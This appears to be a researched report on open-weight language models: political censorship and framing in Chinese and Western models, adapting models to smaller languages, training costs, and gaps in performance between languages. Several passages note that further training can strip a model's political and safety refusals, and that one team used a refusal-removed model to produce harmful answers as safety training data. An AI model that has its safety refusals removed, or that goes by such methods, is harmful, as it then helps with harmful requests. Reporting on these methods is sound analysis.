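CAISI has a stake in these results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the figures wrong, and other researchers have found the same pattern. But a test that uses only Chinese talking points can't show whether American models repeat their own government's talking points. CAISI's 2026 reports on newer Chinese models, such as its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, contain no political results.

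The language of a question affects Western models' answers too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers got answers more favourable to Beijing from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. The likely cause is the Chinese training text, much of which was written under censorship. Noels and colleagues cite a study by Ahmed and Knockel in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when the question was in Simplified characters, used on the mainland, but not in Traditional ones, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This difference suggests that the cause is the training text rather than the Chinese language itself.

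Something similar may happen with Russian. Cook, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes an audit of DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine. Several answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points, while answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate. DeepSeek does not answer to a Russian regulator at home, so Russian training text is again a plausible cause.

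Chinese models also differ too much to be treated as one category. Frank compared how 38 models treated 32 sensitive questions about China and 32 matching questions about other countries. Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B censored the questions about China 74 percentage points more often than the matching ones, but for 29 models the gap was at most 10 points in either direction. Those 29 included Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the leading Western models. Amazon's Nova was the only Western model with a large gap, at 38 points.

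(An earlier version with eight questions had put Kimi K2's gap at 88 points, and it fell to 9 with 32. Small political tests of this kind deserve very little trust.)

Kimi K2's small gap in Frank's study is compatible with the high refusal rates that Liu, Yu and colleagues found. Frank mostly asked about events and policies, while Liu, Yu and colleagues asked for help with political activity, and a model that describes a protest can still refuse to help organise one. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested a later version of Kimi.

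### Other governments and companies

The two Russian models that Noels and colleagues tested, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. Many of their refusals were stock messages. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to a search page.

American companies have restricted their models' political answers even though no law required it. Before the 2024 elections, Google limited the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer, first in the United States and then in India and other countries. In a study by Noels and colleagues, Gemini with its default safety filters refused more often than any other Western model tested. It refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

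Google's filters, like the Russian ones, were strictest about politics close to home. The motives probably differ, since fearing a scandal over a wrong polling date is not the same as wanting to hide a massacre. But the immediate result is much the same for a voter who wants to know what a candidate stands for. Some of Gemini's replies were also wrongly counted as refusals. The AI grader counted one because the reply pointed out that two well-known people are called Michael Collins.

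Several other governments set legal limits that could affect what models say:

- In March 2024 India's IT ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, then dropped the requirement within weeks.
- Germany and several other European countries make it a crime to deny the Holocaust.
- The United Arab Emirates has a cybercrime law that punishes people for mocking the state online.
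- In the United States, a 2025 presidential order tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of "ideological neutrality".

These laws differ greatly in what they forbid and how much criticism of the government they allow. None of them sets up a system like China's, which approves AI services in advance against a list of political subjects. Their effect on models is hard to judge, partly because researchers have concentrated on China. Noels and colleagues, for example, included no model from India or the Gulf.

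The political lean of Western models differs from a government's list of banned subjects, but it can still slant an answer, and users may find it as hard to notice as an official talking point. Rozado found left-leaning chat models, and Noels and colleagues cite a study in which larger models such as Llama 3 70B leaned progressive while smaller ones stayed closer to neutral.

OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) says that American models often refuse to criticise foreign autocrats such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic leaders. The page is an AI-generated summary, and its claim seems to conflict with Frank's finding that the leading Western models treated Chinese and Western subjects alike. Both could be true, because Frank's questions were mostly about events rather than leaders.

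### Do models built on Chinese weights keep the behaviour?

Some derived models give officially framed answers. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-7B by training a small Qwen model on answers from its much larger R1. In Frank's test, the model gave such answers to 78% of the questions in Chinese. Both of its parent models are Chinese, so it is unclear from this result which of them the behavior came from.

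The best-known contrary result comes from CTGT, an American company that trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which either refused sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the new model did not pick up this behaviour. DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's responded that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

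CTGT used 152 pairs of questions but only one pair of models, and it doesn't know why the behaviour didn't carry over. One possible reason is that it built the new model for financial work, so the training answers may have included little about politics. CTGT also sells models made by this method, although it says it doesn't use Chinese models to make them.

Training a model on another model's answers is also different from starting with that model's weights. The coding company Cursor started with existing weights when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. A model built this way starts with all the effects of the Chinese developer's tuning, and further training on code is unlikely to change how it answers questions about Tiananmen. Pan and Xu mention similar worries about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that uses Qwen.

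Developers can often remove political refusals with further training. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Albergotti points out that the same kind of retraining can also remove safety refusals.

Developers who don't test for the behaviour may not notice it, particularly if they check only in English or count only refusals. It can also affect answers to questions that aren't about politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because an inscription on nearby rocks praises Mao Zedong.

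## What can speakers of smaller languages do with open weights?

Speakers of smaller languages can train an existing model further on their own language, for a small fraction of the cost of training a new one, or run it unchanged on their own computers. Projects that retrained models mostly report better scores in the target language. They also report losses, often in skills the original developer had trained into the model.

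### Adapting a model step by step

Suppose a Tanzanian university wants to build a model that handles Swahili medical questions for clinics like Neema's. It starts by choosing a base model. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) chose Alibaba's Qwen3 for the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool*. Qwen3 had the best scores on their tests, came in several small sizes, and had a licence that lets anyone change and republish it. The new model may inherit faults from its base, such as a political slant, that are hard to spot when the base model's developer keeps the training data private.

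Developers often publish two versions of a model, one with pretraining only and one that also has instruction and safety training. People adapting a model to a smaller language tend to start with the first, because further pretraining would disturb the instruction and safety training in the second. They then have to do the refusal training themselves.

Next, the university can add Swahili pieces to the model's vocabulary or replace the vocabulary altogether. Corrêa and colleagues replaced Qwen3's 151,000 pieces with 49,000 chosen for Portuguese. A model represents each piece as a list of numbers, and giving the new pieces random numbers would have made its text gibberish. The team used a program that expresses each new piece as a mix of pieces found in both vocabularies, based on a second model that already uses the new vocabulary. The program then makes the same mix from Qwen3's numbers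 for the shared pieces. The models still got worse at predicting Portuguese until further training repaired the damage.

Keeping the old vocabulary avoids that damage but can make training less efficient. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on Singapore's models for Southeast Asian languages, describes adapting NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 without changing its tokenizer. That tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer, so the same training budget covers much less text in those languages.

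The next step is continued pretraining. The main danger is forgetting, because the training changes the same parameters that hold the model's existing skills. A model trained only on Swahili for weeks may get worse at English, mathematics or code. The usual protection is to mix in text like that used in the original training. *Latxa* (2024), which presents a set of Basque models built on Llama 2, added 500,000 English documents for this reason. SEA-LION's mix included code, mathematics and sentences paired with their English translations.

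The model also has to learn to follow instructions. Few languages have millions of sample conversations written by people, so teams usually translate or generate them. Models generated all 4.1 million of the Tucano 2 examples. Generating examples is quick, but the new model can pick up mistakes in Swahili from the older model that wrote its examples.

Safety examples come next. A university that started with a finished chatbot can't assume that it will still refuse harmful requests after further training, because ordinary training examples give it no practice in refusing. The university needs local harmful requests paired with refusals, and sensitive but harmless ones, such as Neema's question about morphine, paired with proper answers. Corrêa and colleagues made about 28,000 pairs of better and worse answers to harmful and harmless requests. They got the bad answers to harmful requests from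 a version of Qwen2.5 whose refusals had already been removed. They took the harmful requests from HarmfulQA, an existing collection that may not cover dangers particular to Brazil.

Finally, the university should compare the result with the base model in both English and Swahili, and on both refusals and knowledge. An average can hide a loss here too. On a test of recognising unsafe content, the score of SEA-LION's larger model rose from 0 to 65.6 in Tamil but fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino. The test doesn't measure how often the model itself refuses.

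### What adaptation costs

A common rule of thumb for the computation that training takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to compute how the parameters should change. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^10) = 2.4 × 10^21 operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 6 million seconds, or about 1,700 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $4,200.

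Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 300 times as much computation, or about 500,000 GPU-hours and $1.25 million.

The SEA-LION report gives the hours its team actually used, so readers can check the rule against them. Both models in the report use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those parameters.

| Continued pretraining | Parameters used per token | Tokens | GPU-hours by the rule | GPU-hours used |
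|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, 30 billion parameters | 3 billion | 150 billion | 1,900 | 3,700 |
| SEA-LION, 120 billion parameters | 12 billion | 33.5 billion | 1,700 | 6,000 |

The real figures are about 2 and 3.6 times the estimates, probably because it is hard to keep every GPU busy with models of this kind. Even 6,000 hours would cost only $15,000 at the assumed price, which many universities could afford.

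Producing the data can take more resources than training the model. Corrêa and colleagues used 14,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity to generate artificial Portuguese text, and 2,326 to continue pretraining three models. Neither figure covers people's time, which is probably the largest expense for a language whose texts are still on paper.

The same team also trained a small Portuguese model from scratch on 408 billion tokens. It scored 20.6 on average, on a scale where 0 is about what guessing would give. A slightly smaller model, adapted from Qwen3 by training on 50 billion new tokens, scored 35.4. The two were level on easier tests, but on exam questions and reasoning the model trained from scratch scored 1.0 and the adapted one 30.8. Qwen3 had already been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which no Portuguese project could pay for by itself.

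### SEA-LION in Southeast Asia

AI Singapore, a national research programme, has changed the base model for SEA-LION several times. Earlier versions were built on Llama, Gemma or Qwen, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). Version 4.8, from September 2026, is built on Nemotron 3. The table compares the finished models with NVIDIA's own chat versions of Nemotron 3 on SEA-HELM, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages.

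| Language | NVIDIA, 30 billion | SEA-LION, 30 billion | NVIDIA, 120 billion | SEA-LION, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
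| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Adaptation helped most in the languages the base model handled poorly. Burmese and Tamil gained the most relative to where they started, but they still trail the other languages, and Burmese remains very weak. Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled well, gained little at either model size, and the smaller model's Thai score fell slightly.

AI Singapore ran these tests itself, on its own benchmark, and some of the larger model's gains are less impressive than they look. NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model scored lower in Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil than the company's model a quarter of that size, so something was probably wrong with how it answered in those languages. Part of the improvement may just come from fixing that problem.

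Filipino scores rose by four to six points even though the extra pretraining text contained no Filipino. The report attributes the gain to other languages and general improvement, but the later instruction examples did include Filipino, which could account for much of it.

Finally, the team merged each model with one of NVIDIA's chat models, combining the parameters of the two related models into one set. Merging can restore some of what new training has overwritten.

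Because the team can change base models, it can continue the project if one developer stops publishing weights, and it can keep its text collections and tests. But the team has to repeat the training after each change, and the new model can be worse in some respects. Nemotron's tokenizer, for example, is worse for Khmer, Lao and Tamil.

### Tucano 2 and Portuguese

Tucano 2, a University of Bonn project from March 2026, adapted three sizes of Qwen3 on 50 to 100 billion tokens of Portuguese. The team mixed in no English. Each cell shows the score before and after:

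| Original model | Easier tests | Harder tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 26.4 → 39.9 | 32.4 → 30.8 | 29.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 40.9 → 48.0 | 48.0 → 47.8 | 44.5 → 47.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.5 → 57.4 | 63.2 → 61.0 | 57.9 → 59.2 |

All the gain came from the easier tests. On the harder ones, every model did slightly worse than before, which looks like mild forgetting. The overall gain also shrank as the models got bigger, from six points to just over one. If that continues, adapting a very large model to a well-resourced language may hardly be worth the effort.

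The trade-off is sharper in the finished chatbots. The largest one scored 56.2 on knowledge and reasoning in Portuguese, against 42.3 for Qwen's own 4-billion-parameter chatbot. But it scored 41.7 against Qwen's 79.3 on following instructions and 47.6 against 86.6 on writing code, and it did much worse with long texts. Corrêa and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to their training examples, which included little code and no long documents. Alibaba had put a great deal of work into those skills, and Corrêa's team had to start again without it.

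The team did its own testing here too. Portuguese is also not a small language, since the project had about 320 billion tokens of cleaned text. For most languages in the lower Joshi classes, nobody could assemble even 1% of that.

### Latam-GPT

Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, developed Latam-GPT with partners across the region. President Gabriel Boric launched it on 10 February 2026, and IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* describes it as a public good for governments, universities and companies to build on. It works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and its developers plan to add Indigenous languages gradually. They published the weights of version 1.0 in May under Meta's licence, according to *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026).

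As that name suggests, the model started as Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports further training on over 300 billion tokens, much of it text from the region. By the rule above, that would take about 88,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter example.

LatamGPT's release didn't compare the model with Llama 3.1, the model it was built from, according to *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an outside researcher's blog post. The post argues that this is the comparison that matters, since a comparison with GPT-4 would reveal little about what the extra training achieved. A companion post, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, also compares LatamGPT with Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, two newer open models less than half its size. That test is hard because Llama 3.1 came out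 in 2024, but it is fair because a Chilean ministry choosing a model today could download a newer one.

Regional training doesn't guarantee better regional knowledge. In the Wikidata study, PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4.1 mini on questions about Latin American culture.

### Africa and India

The African evidence shows most clearly that computing power isn't always what's missing. *Few-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer for Prompting Large Language Models in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) reports that training an open model further took about 99 hours for Hausa, 4.3 hours for Kinyarwanda and 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, for Luganda. Although Luganda has millions of speakers, the researchers probably had almost no text to train on, and a faster computer wouldn't have helped.

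*Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models in the country's languages. The project is still collecting data, so there is no model to test yet.

In India, Sarvam built its 2025 model, Sarvam-M, on Mistral Small, an open-weight model from France. Its later 105-billion-parameter model uses a tokenizer designed for Indian languages, which is why it needs so few tokens for text in Odia or Santali. The Tucano group has also applied its methods to Hindi and Bengali, in the models LilMoo and LilTii.

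### Apertus and what full openness adds

Switzerland's Apertus project chose the expensive option of training from scratch. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training the first models on up to 4,096 GPUs. By the rule, the larger model needed more than 4 million GPU-hours. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English.

They count 1,811 languages in the pretraining text, while Xu and colleagues say only that there were over 1,000. The higher number comes from the language labels in FineWeb2, where the text labelled as one of the smallest languages often turned out to be mostly in a larger, related language. The instruction examples cover 149 languages, which is probably a better guide to how many languages the model can converse in.

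People adapting a model to their language get several things from Apertus that Qwen or Llama can't give them. One is a way to protect the model against forgetting what it has already learned. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model for European Portuguese from EuroLLM, another European model, and including EuroLLM's original training mixture of about 40 billion tokens in the new training data. Nobody outside Alibaba could do that with Qwen3, because its training data isn't public.

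Xu and colleagues also published a copy of the model after each stage of its later training. A team that disliked the final round of safety tuning could go back to the copy made before it and keep the earlier training. Anyone can also search the training text for test questions to check whether a high score in Telugu came from memorization.

AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus. One reason was knowing exactly what data went into a model, according to AI Singapore's Leslie Teo, cited by Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Teo also said that full openness rules out some data, which hurts performance. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works extensively with Apertus, told Ibrahim that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested version 1.5 and found it improved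 but hasn't yet used it for clients.

The best result for a small language is in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The Apertus team reports that bilingual raters gave version 1.5 of its own model 77.1 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a form of Romansh, compared with 51.8 for the first version. Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* reports that the Romansh language organisation credits training material and research from a translation system the University of Zurich had built for it. If that's right, the improvement depended on an organisation that had been looking after the language's texts, and most small languages don't have such an organisation with a university to help it.

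### Running a model without retraining it

Anyone with a downloaded model can also use it as it is. The main requirement is memory, roughly the number of parameters times the size of each. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 4 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Latam-GPT would need 35 gigabytes even with that compression, more than most clinics' computers have. The Apertus developers have released 16 smaller models, called Apertus Mini, to demonstrate ways of shrinking models, according to Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*.

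Compression usually reduces a model's accuracy somewhat, and the loss may differ between languages. A clinic should test the compressed version in Swahili before trusting it.

Many public bodies care about open weights because of privacy. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to a version of Apertus that it runs in-house. Ibrahim reports that the canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages. Neema's patients would have the same protection if their details never left the laptop, unless it was stolen.

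A local model also keeps working when the network fails, and the developer can't raise its price, replace it with a version that writes worse Swahili, or block a whole country from using it. Some people who build on Apertus design for machines with no outside connection, which is one aim of the Hack Apertus programming events.

A developer can't withdraw or correct a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. If a clinic uses such a copy, someone there has to install new versions, and until they do, the model will keep giving the dosing advice that was current when its training ended.

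The bigger problem is quality. On the HealMed medical questions in Swahili and Zulu, the closed models scored well above all the others. An offline model may be good enough to help Neema draft a referral letter, but she would be safer looking up the dose of a syrup in a printed table.

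## Do open weights narrow or widen the gap between languages?

Speakers of many smaller languages can now download better open-weight models than they could two years ago. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by a wider margin in those languages than in German or Spanish, and much of what people build with open weights is for languages that already have plenty of models.

### What would count as narrowing?

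A language can improve and still fall further behind English. Suppose a new generation of open models changes the scores on some test like this (the numbers are invented):

| | English | Igbo | Gap | Igbo as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 50% |
| After | 90 | 40 | 50 points | 44% |

Igbo speakers now have a better model, but the gap with English has grown from 30 points to 50. How much the wider gap matters depends on what they use the model for. Someone asking about a child's fever needs a correct answer, whatever the English score is. Someone competing for online work with people who use AI in English may be worse off despite the improvement.

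A small gap between languages does not always mean that a model performs well in them. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had no detectable gap between English and other languages on a mathematics test, but its average accuracy in the other languages was only 54%.

Who controls the model is a separate question. A Nigerian laboratory's own Igbo model might score 35, five points below one from California. Some people would still prefer it, because the laboratory could correct the model's mistakes and no foreign company could withdraw it.

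### Counting models by language

The main evidence that the gap is widening comes from *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026). It counts the models and datasets for each of 6,003 languages with at least one documented word, using archived copies of Hugging Face from each December between 2020 and 2025.

English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia and Kwangali in Namibia, gained an average of 4.15.

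When the researchers ranked the languages by number of models, the number fell roughly in proportion to rank^−α. Down to rank 116, α is 0.89, so the 100th language has about 46% fewer models than the 50th. Below rank 116, α is 1.69, so the 400th has about 69% fewer than the 200th. Maithili, spoken in India and Nepal, ranks 116th, and nearly all the languages above it are official languages of a state or an international body.

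Occhini and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that Foroutan and colleagues used for tokenizers:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average of x)

Here xᵢ is the number of models for language i, and n is the number of languages. G is 0 if every language has the same number of models and close to 1 if one language has nearly all of them. For example, if nine languages have one model each and the tenth has 91, G is 1,620 / 2,000 = 0.81.

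The real figure was 0.910. It rose to 0.966 when Occhini and colleagues counted only monolingual models and datasets. Multilingual models evidently provide much of what the smaller languages have.

The number of people who speak a language explains little of how many models it has. Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers tends to have only about twice as many models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, while Chittagonian, from Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model.

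Languages with unusually many models for their size are mostly European, including several Sámi languages and some with no remaining native speakers, such as Latin. The researchers credit the European Union's support for minority languages and, for Latin, academic prestige and copyright-free texts. But national wealth doesn't guarantee a model, since the 2,171 languages without one include clusters in California and Queensland.

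### How much can the counts prove?

Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a count of models measures effort. Many uploads to Hugging Face are compressed copies or slight variations of an existing model, and a thousand of those may be less useful than one good new model. One upload can also serve many languages. Qwen 3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, according to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, but adds only one to the count for each.

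To test their result, the researchers also counted the benchmarks for each language in published papers and found a similar concentration, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of Hugging Face. However, a benchmark is also a sign of effort, and its existence doesn't show how well any model scores.

Absolute numbers can also make a steady situation look like a worsening one. Suppose English had 200,000 models and Wolaytta had 17 (made-up figures). If English gained 50,000 a year and Wolaytta gained 4, both would be growing by about 25%. The difference between their totals would grow every year, while the ratio would stay almost the same.

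A rising Gini coefficient doesn't mean that anyone is worse off. In the example with ten languages, suppose each of the nine small ones goes from one model to two and the large one goes from 91 to 991. G rises from 0.81 to 0.88, even though every language has more models than before.

Occhini and colleagues also describe English as "overresourced", because another English model adds little to what people can already do with AI. If they're right, most of those 50,000 models do English speakers little good, and the counts overstate the advantage of speaking English.

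The biggest obstacle to answering this question is that we can't compare today's gap with the gap in a world without open weights. The Joshi classes already showed extreme inequality between languages in 2020. If developers had never published any weights, that inequality might have grown more slowly, or smaller languages might have had even less coverage.

A second analysis in the same study looks more encouraging. The researchers added up the speakers of all languages that had at least one openly available conversational model. This total rose steeply from the start because a single release can add dozens of languages, whereas mobile phones and personal computers spread slowly at first. However, the total relies on what developers say their models cover, and it counts people who speak several languages more than once.

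These figures also don't measure how many people in each country use open models. A whole health ministry could run on one downloaded copy, and a hundred uploaded models might have no users. The study is good evidence that developers' effort goes mostly to languages that already have many resources, but weak evidence that open weights are the cause or that speakers of other languages are worse off.

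### Open and closed models in the same languages

Test scores come closer to what a speaker would notice. Burkert and colleagues tested how well 53 models translate sentences out of English and back, and published the results by language. Three AI judges compared each returned sentence with the English original, so they didn't have to process the other language. A score of 1 means the translation kept the whole meaning.

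The table shows average scores on the 50 hardest sentences. The high-resource group has nine languages, including German, Chinese and Arabic. The middle group has ten, including Czech, Tamil and Khmer, and the low-resource group has ten, including Tagalog, Kinyarwanda and Fijian.

| Model | Weights | High-resource | Middle | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Closed | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
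| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | Closed | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | Open | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

(The low-resource figures for the open models are worked out from their rounded overall averages, so they could be off by about 0.02.)

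The open models scored close to GPT-5.5 in high-resource languages but fell much further behind in low-resource ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed it by 0.05 in the high-resource group and 0.17 in the low-resource group. In German, Gemma 4 scored 0.93, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.91. In Khmer, GPT-5.5 scored 0.86, Gemma 4 0.72 and Mistral Large 3 0.39.

Reasoning settings don't explain the gap between the two models. Without extended reasoning, the low-resource average falls to 0.63 for GPT-5.5 and about 0.46 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which leaves them just as far apart.

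Size may explain more, since Gemma 4 31B is small enough to run on a single well-equipped machine and the closed models are probably much larger. The test is also limited, because a good round-trip translation doesn't guarantee that a Khmer speaker would find the Khmer sentence natural.

The same results show how much open models have improved. GPT-4o, a leading closed model in 2024, averages about 0.38 in the low-resource languages. The open models Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all score higher. Across all 53 models, open and closed, the average in these languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest to 0.51 for the newest, while the high-resource average rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap therefore shrank from 0.49 to 0.34, although the high-resource scores had little room left to rise.

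Open and closed models differ in a similar way when they work as agents. In the test by Caciolai and colleagues, the three closed models solved 8.8 to 9.9 percentage points fewer tasks in the ten other languages than in English, and the four open ones 11.9 to 18.4 points fewer. A model that does better in English can therefore be the worse choice for other languages. The open Gemma 4 solved 63.3% of tasks in English and the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.2%, but in the other languages Gemma solved 51.4% and Gemini 53.4%.

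*Nsanku (2026)* reports average translation scores for Ghanaian languages of 26.88 for the best model and 20.87 for the best open model, a 2025 version of Kimi K2. It describes this gap as smaller than in earlier evaluations. Both scores are low, and because the reference texts come from scripture, they are a poor guide to how well a model would translate a clinic's instructions.

On easier tasks, the largest open models have almost caught up with closed ones. In the mathematics test mentioned earlier, the gap between English and other languages was 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.4 for Gemma 4 31B. But many people can't run a model of that size. In the older Gemma 3 family, the gap was 4.1 points for the version with 27 billion parameters, 7.9 for the one with 12 billion and 13.4 for the one with 4 billion. A rural clinic with one laptop would have to use a model about the size of the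 smallest, which does worst in languages other than English.

### When a model acts only if it is confident

A model can answer correctly in two languages and still serve their speakers unequally. Many organisations let a model handle a request alone only when its confidence is above a cutoff, and pass the rest to a person. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one cutoff works equally well for every language.

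The test used 1,000 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. A model had to choose the purpose of each request from 59 options, such as setting an alarm, and give each option a probability. It could act automatically if its top choice had a probability of at least 0.9. When someone asked for the time, GPT-6 Luna chose the correct purpose with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

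| Model | Weights | Handled automatically, English | Handled automatically, Swahili | Average gap when both answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 59% | 36% | 11.2 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Closed | 75% | 41% | 11.7 points |
| Perplexity Decider | Open | 78% | 48% | 8.6 points |

The last column covers all 50 languages other than English and counts only requests that the model got right in both English and the other language. The open model had the smallest gap, but three models are too few to tell whether open weights contributed to this.

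Yao and colleagues also tried three much smaller open models, with roughly 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, on 150 of the requests per language. Here too, the smallest open models had the most trouble outside English. Two of them handled 58% and 45% of the English requests but only 1% in their weakest languages, Amharic and Khmer. The third handled just 13% even in English. On the same requests, GPT-6 Luna handled 60% in English and 24% in Javanese, its weakest language.

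The three main models rarely made errors in any language on the requests they handled, so a company that checked only for errors would not notice that speakers of languages other than English waited for a person more often. With GPT-6 Luna, 32% of all Swahili requests were sent to a person because of the cutoff even though the model's answer was correct, compared with 22% of English requests.

Lowering the cutoff for Swahili doesn't make the languages equal. Even with a separate cutoff for each language, set to target a 5% error rate among handled requests, the models handled 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the other languages on average.

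Translating every request into English beforehand reduced the gap at the 0.9 cutoff to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but a closed OpenAI model did the translation. A clinic that runs an open model to keep patients' messages on its own computer would need a translation model there too.

Training on the languages also worked. An older open model trained on examples in all 51 languages had a gap of only 1.8 points, but its error rate on the requests it handled was 13.9% in its worst language. This result covers one task and one older design, but it fits the idea that open weights help most when somebody has examples in the language to train on.

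### Do adapted models still beat the newest general ones?

Open weights often don't narrow the gap between languages, as far as anyone has checked. SEA-LION and Tucano 2 beat their base models on some tests, but a user can also choose a newer general model.

Corrêa and colleagues built Tucano 2 on Alibaba's Qwen3 and report the best results so far on several Portuguese benchmarks, but by the time they published, Alibaba had already released Qwen 3.5. Any team that adapts a model faces this delay, because collecting data, training and testing take months.

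The newest general models leave little room for improvement in Portuguese. On the hard sentences that Burkert and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 in Brazilian Portuguese and Gemma 4 scored 0.92. Accuracy alone is no longer a strong reason to build a small Portuguese model, but one may still be worth having because it is cheap to run and its makers control it.

The few regional models that researchers have tested on local opinions and culture did no better than general ones.

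An adapted model is most likely to outperform the large developers' models in a language they have neglected, if its makers have good text that those developers lack. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models (2026)* presents models for one such language. GPT-4o did poorly in Wolof, so there should be more room for improvement there than in Portuguese. But the languages whose speakers most need adapted models also tend to have the least text to train on, which makes them the hardest to adapt a model to.

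### Who gains when anyone can build?

Open weights may narrow the gap because they let people adapt a model to their language without waiting for a large developer to support it. Adapting a small model can cost a few thousand dollars in computing time, and a university can try it without permission and keep the result. Occhini and colleagues identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language tools but seem to have the foundations for more, such as text, dictionaries or recordings.

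Maltese suggests that determined institutions can improve how well models handle a language. It has one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl among the 29 languages tested by Burkert and colleagues, but models averaged about 0.74 in it, far above Fijian at 0.29. Burkert and colleagues point to carefully prepared translations and the long-term public support that Maltese receives as an official language of the European Union. The average includes closed models, so the data explains it more than open weights do.

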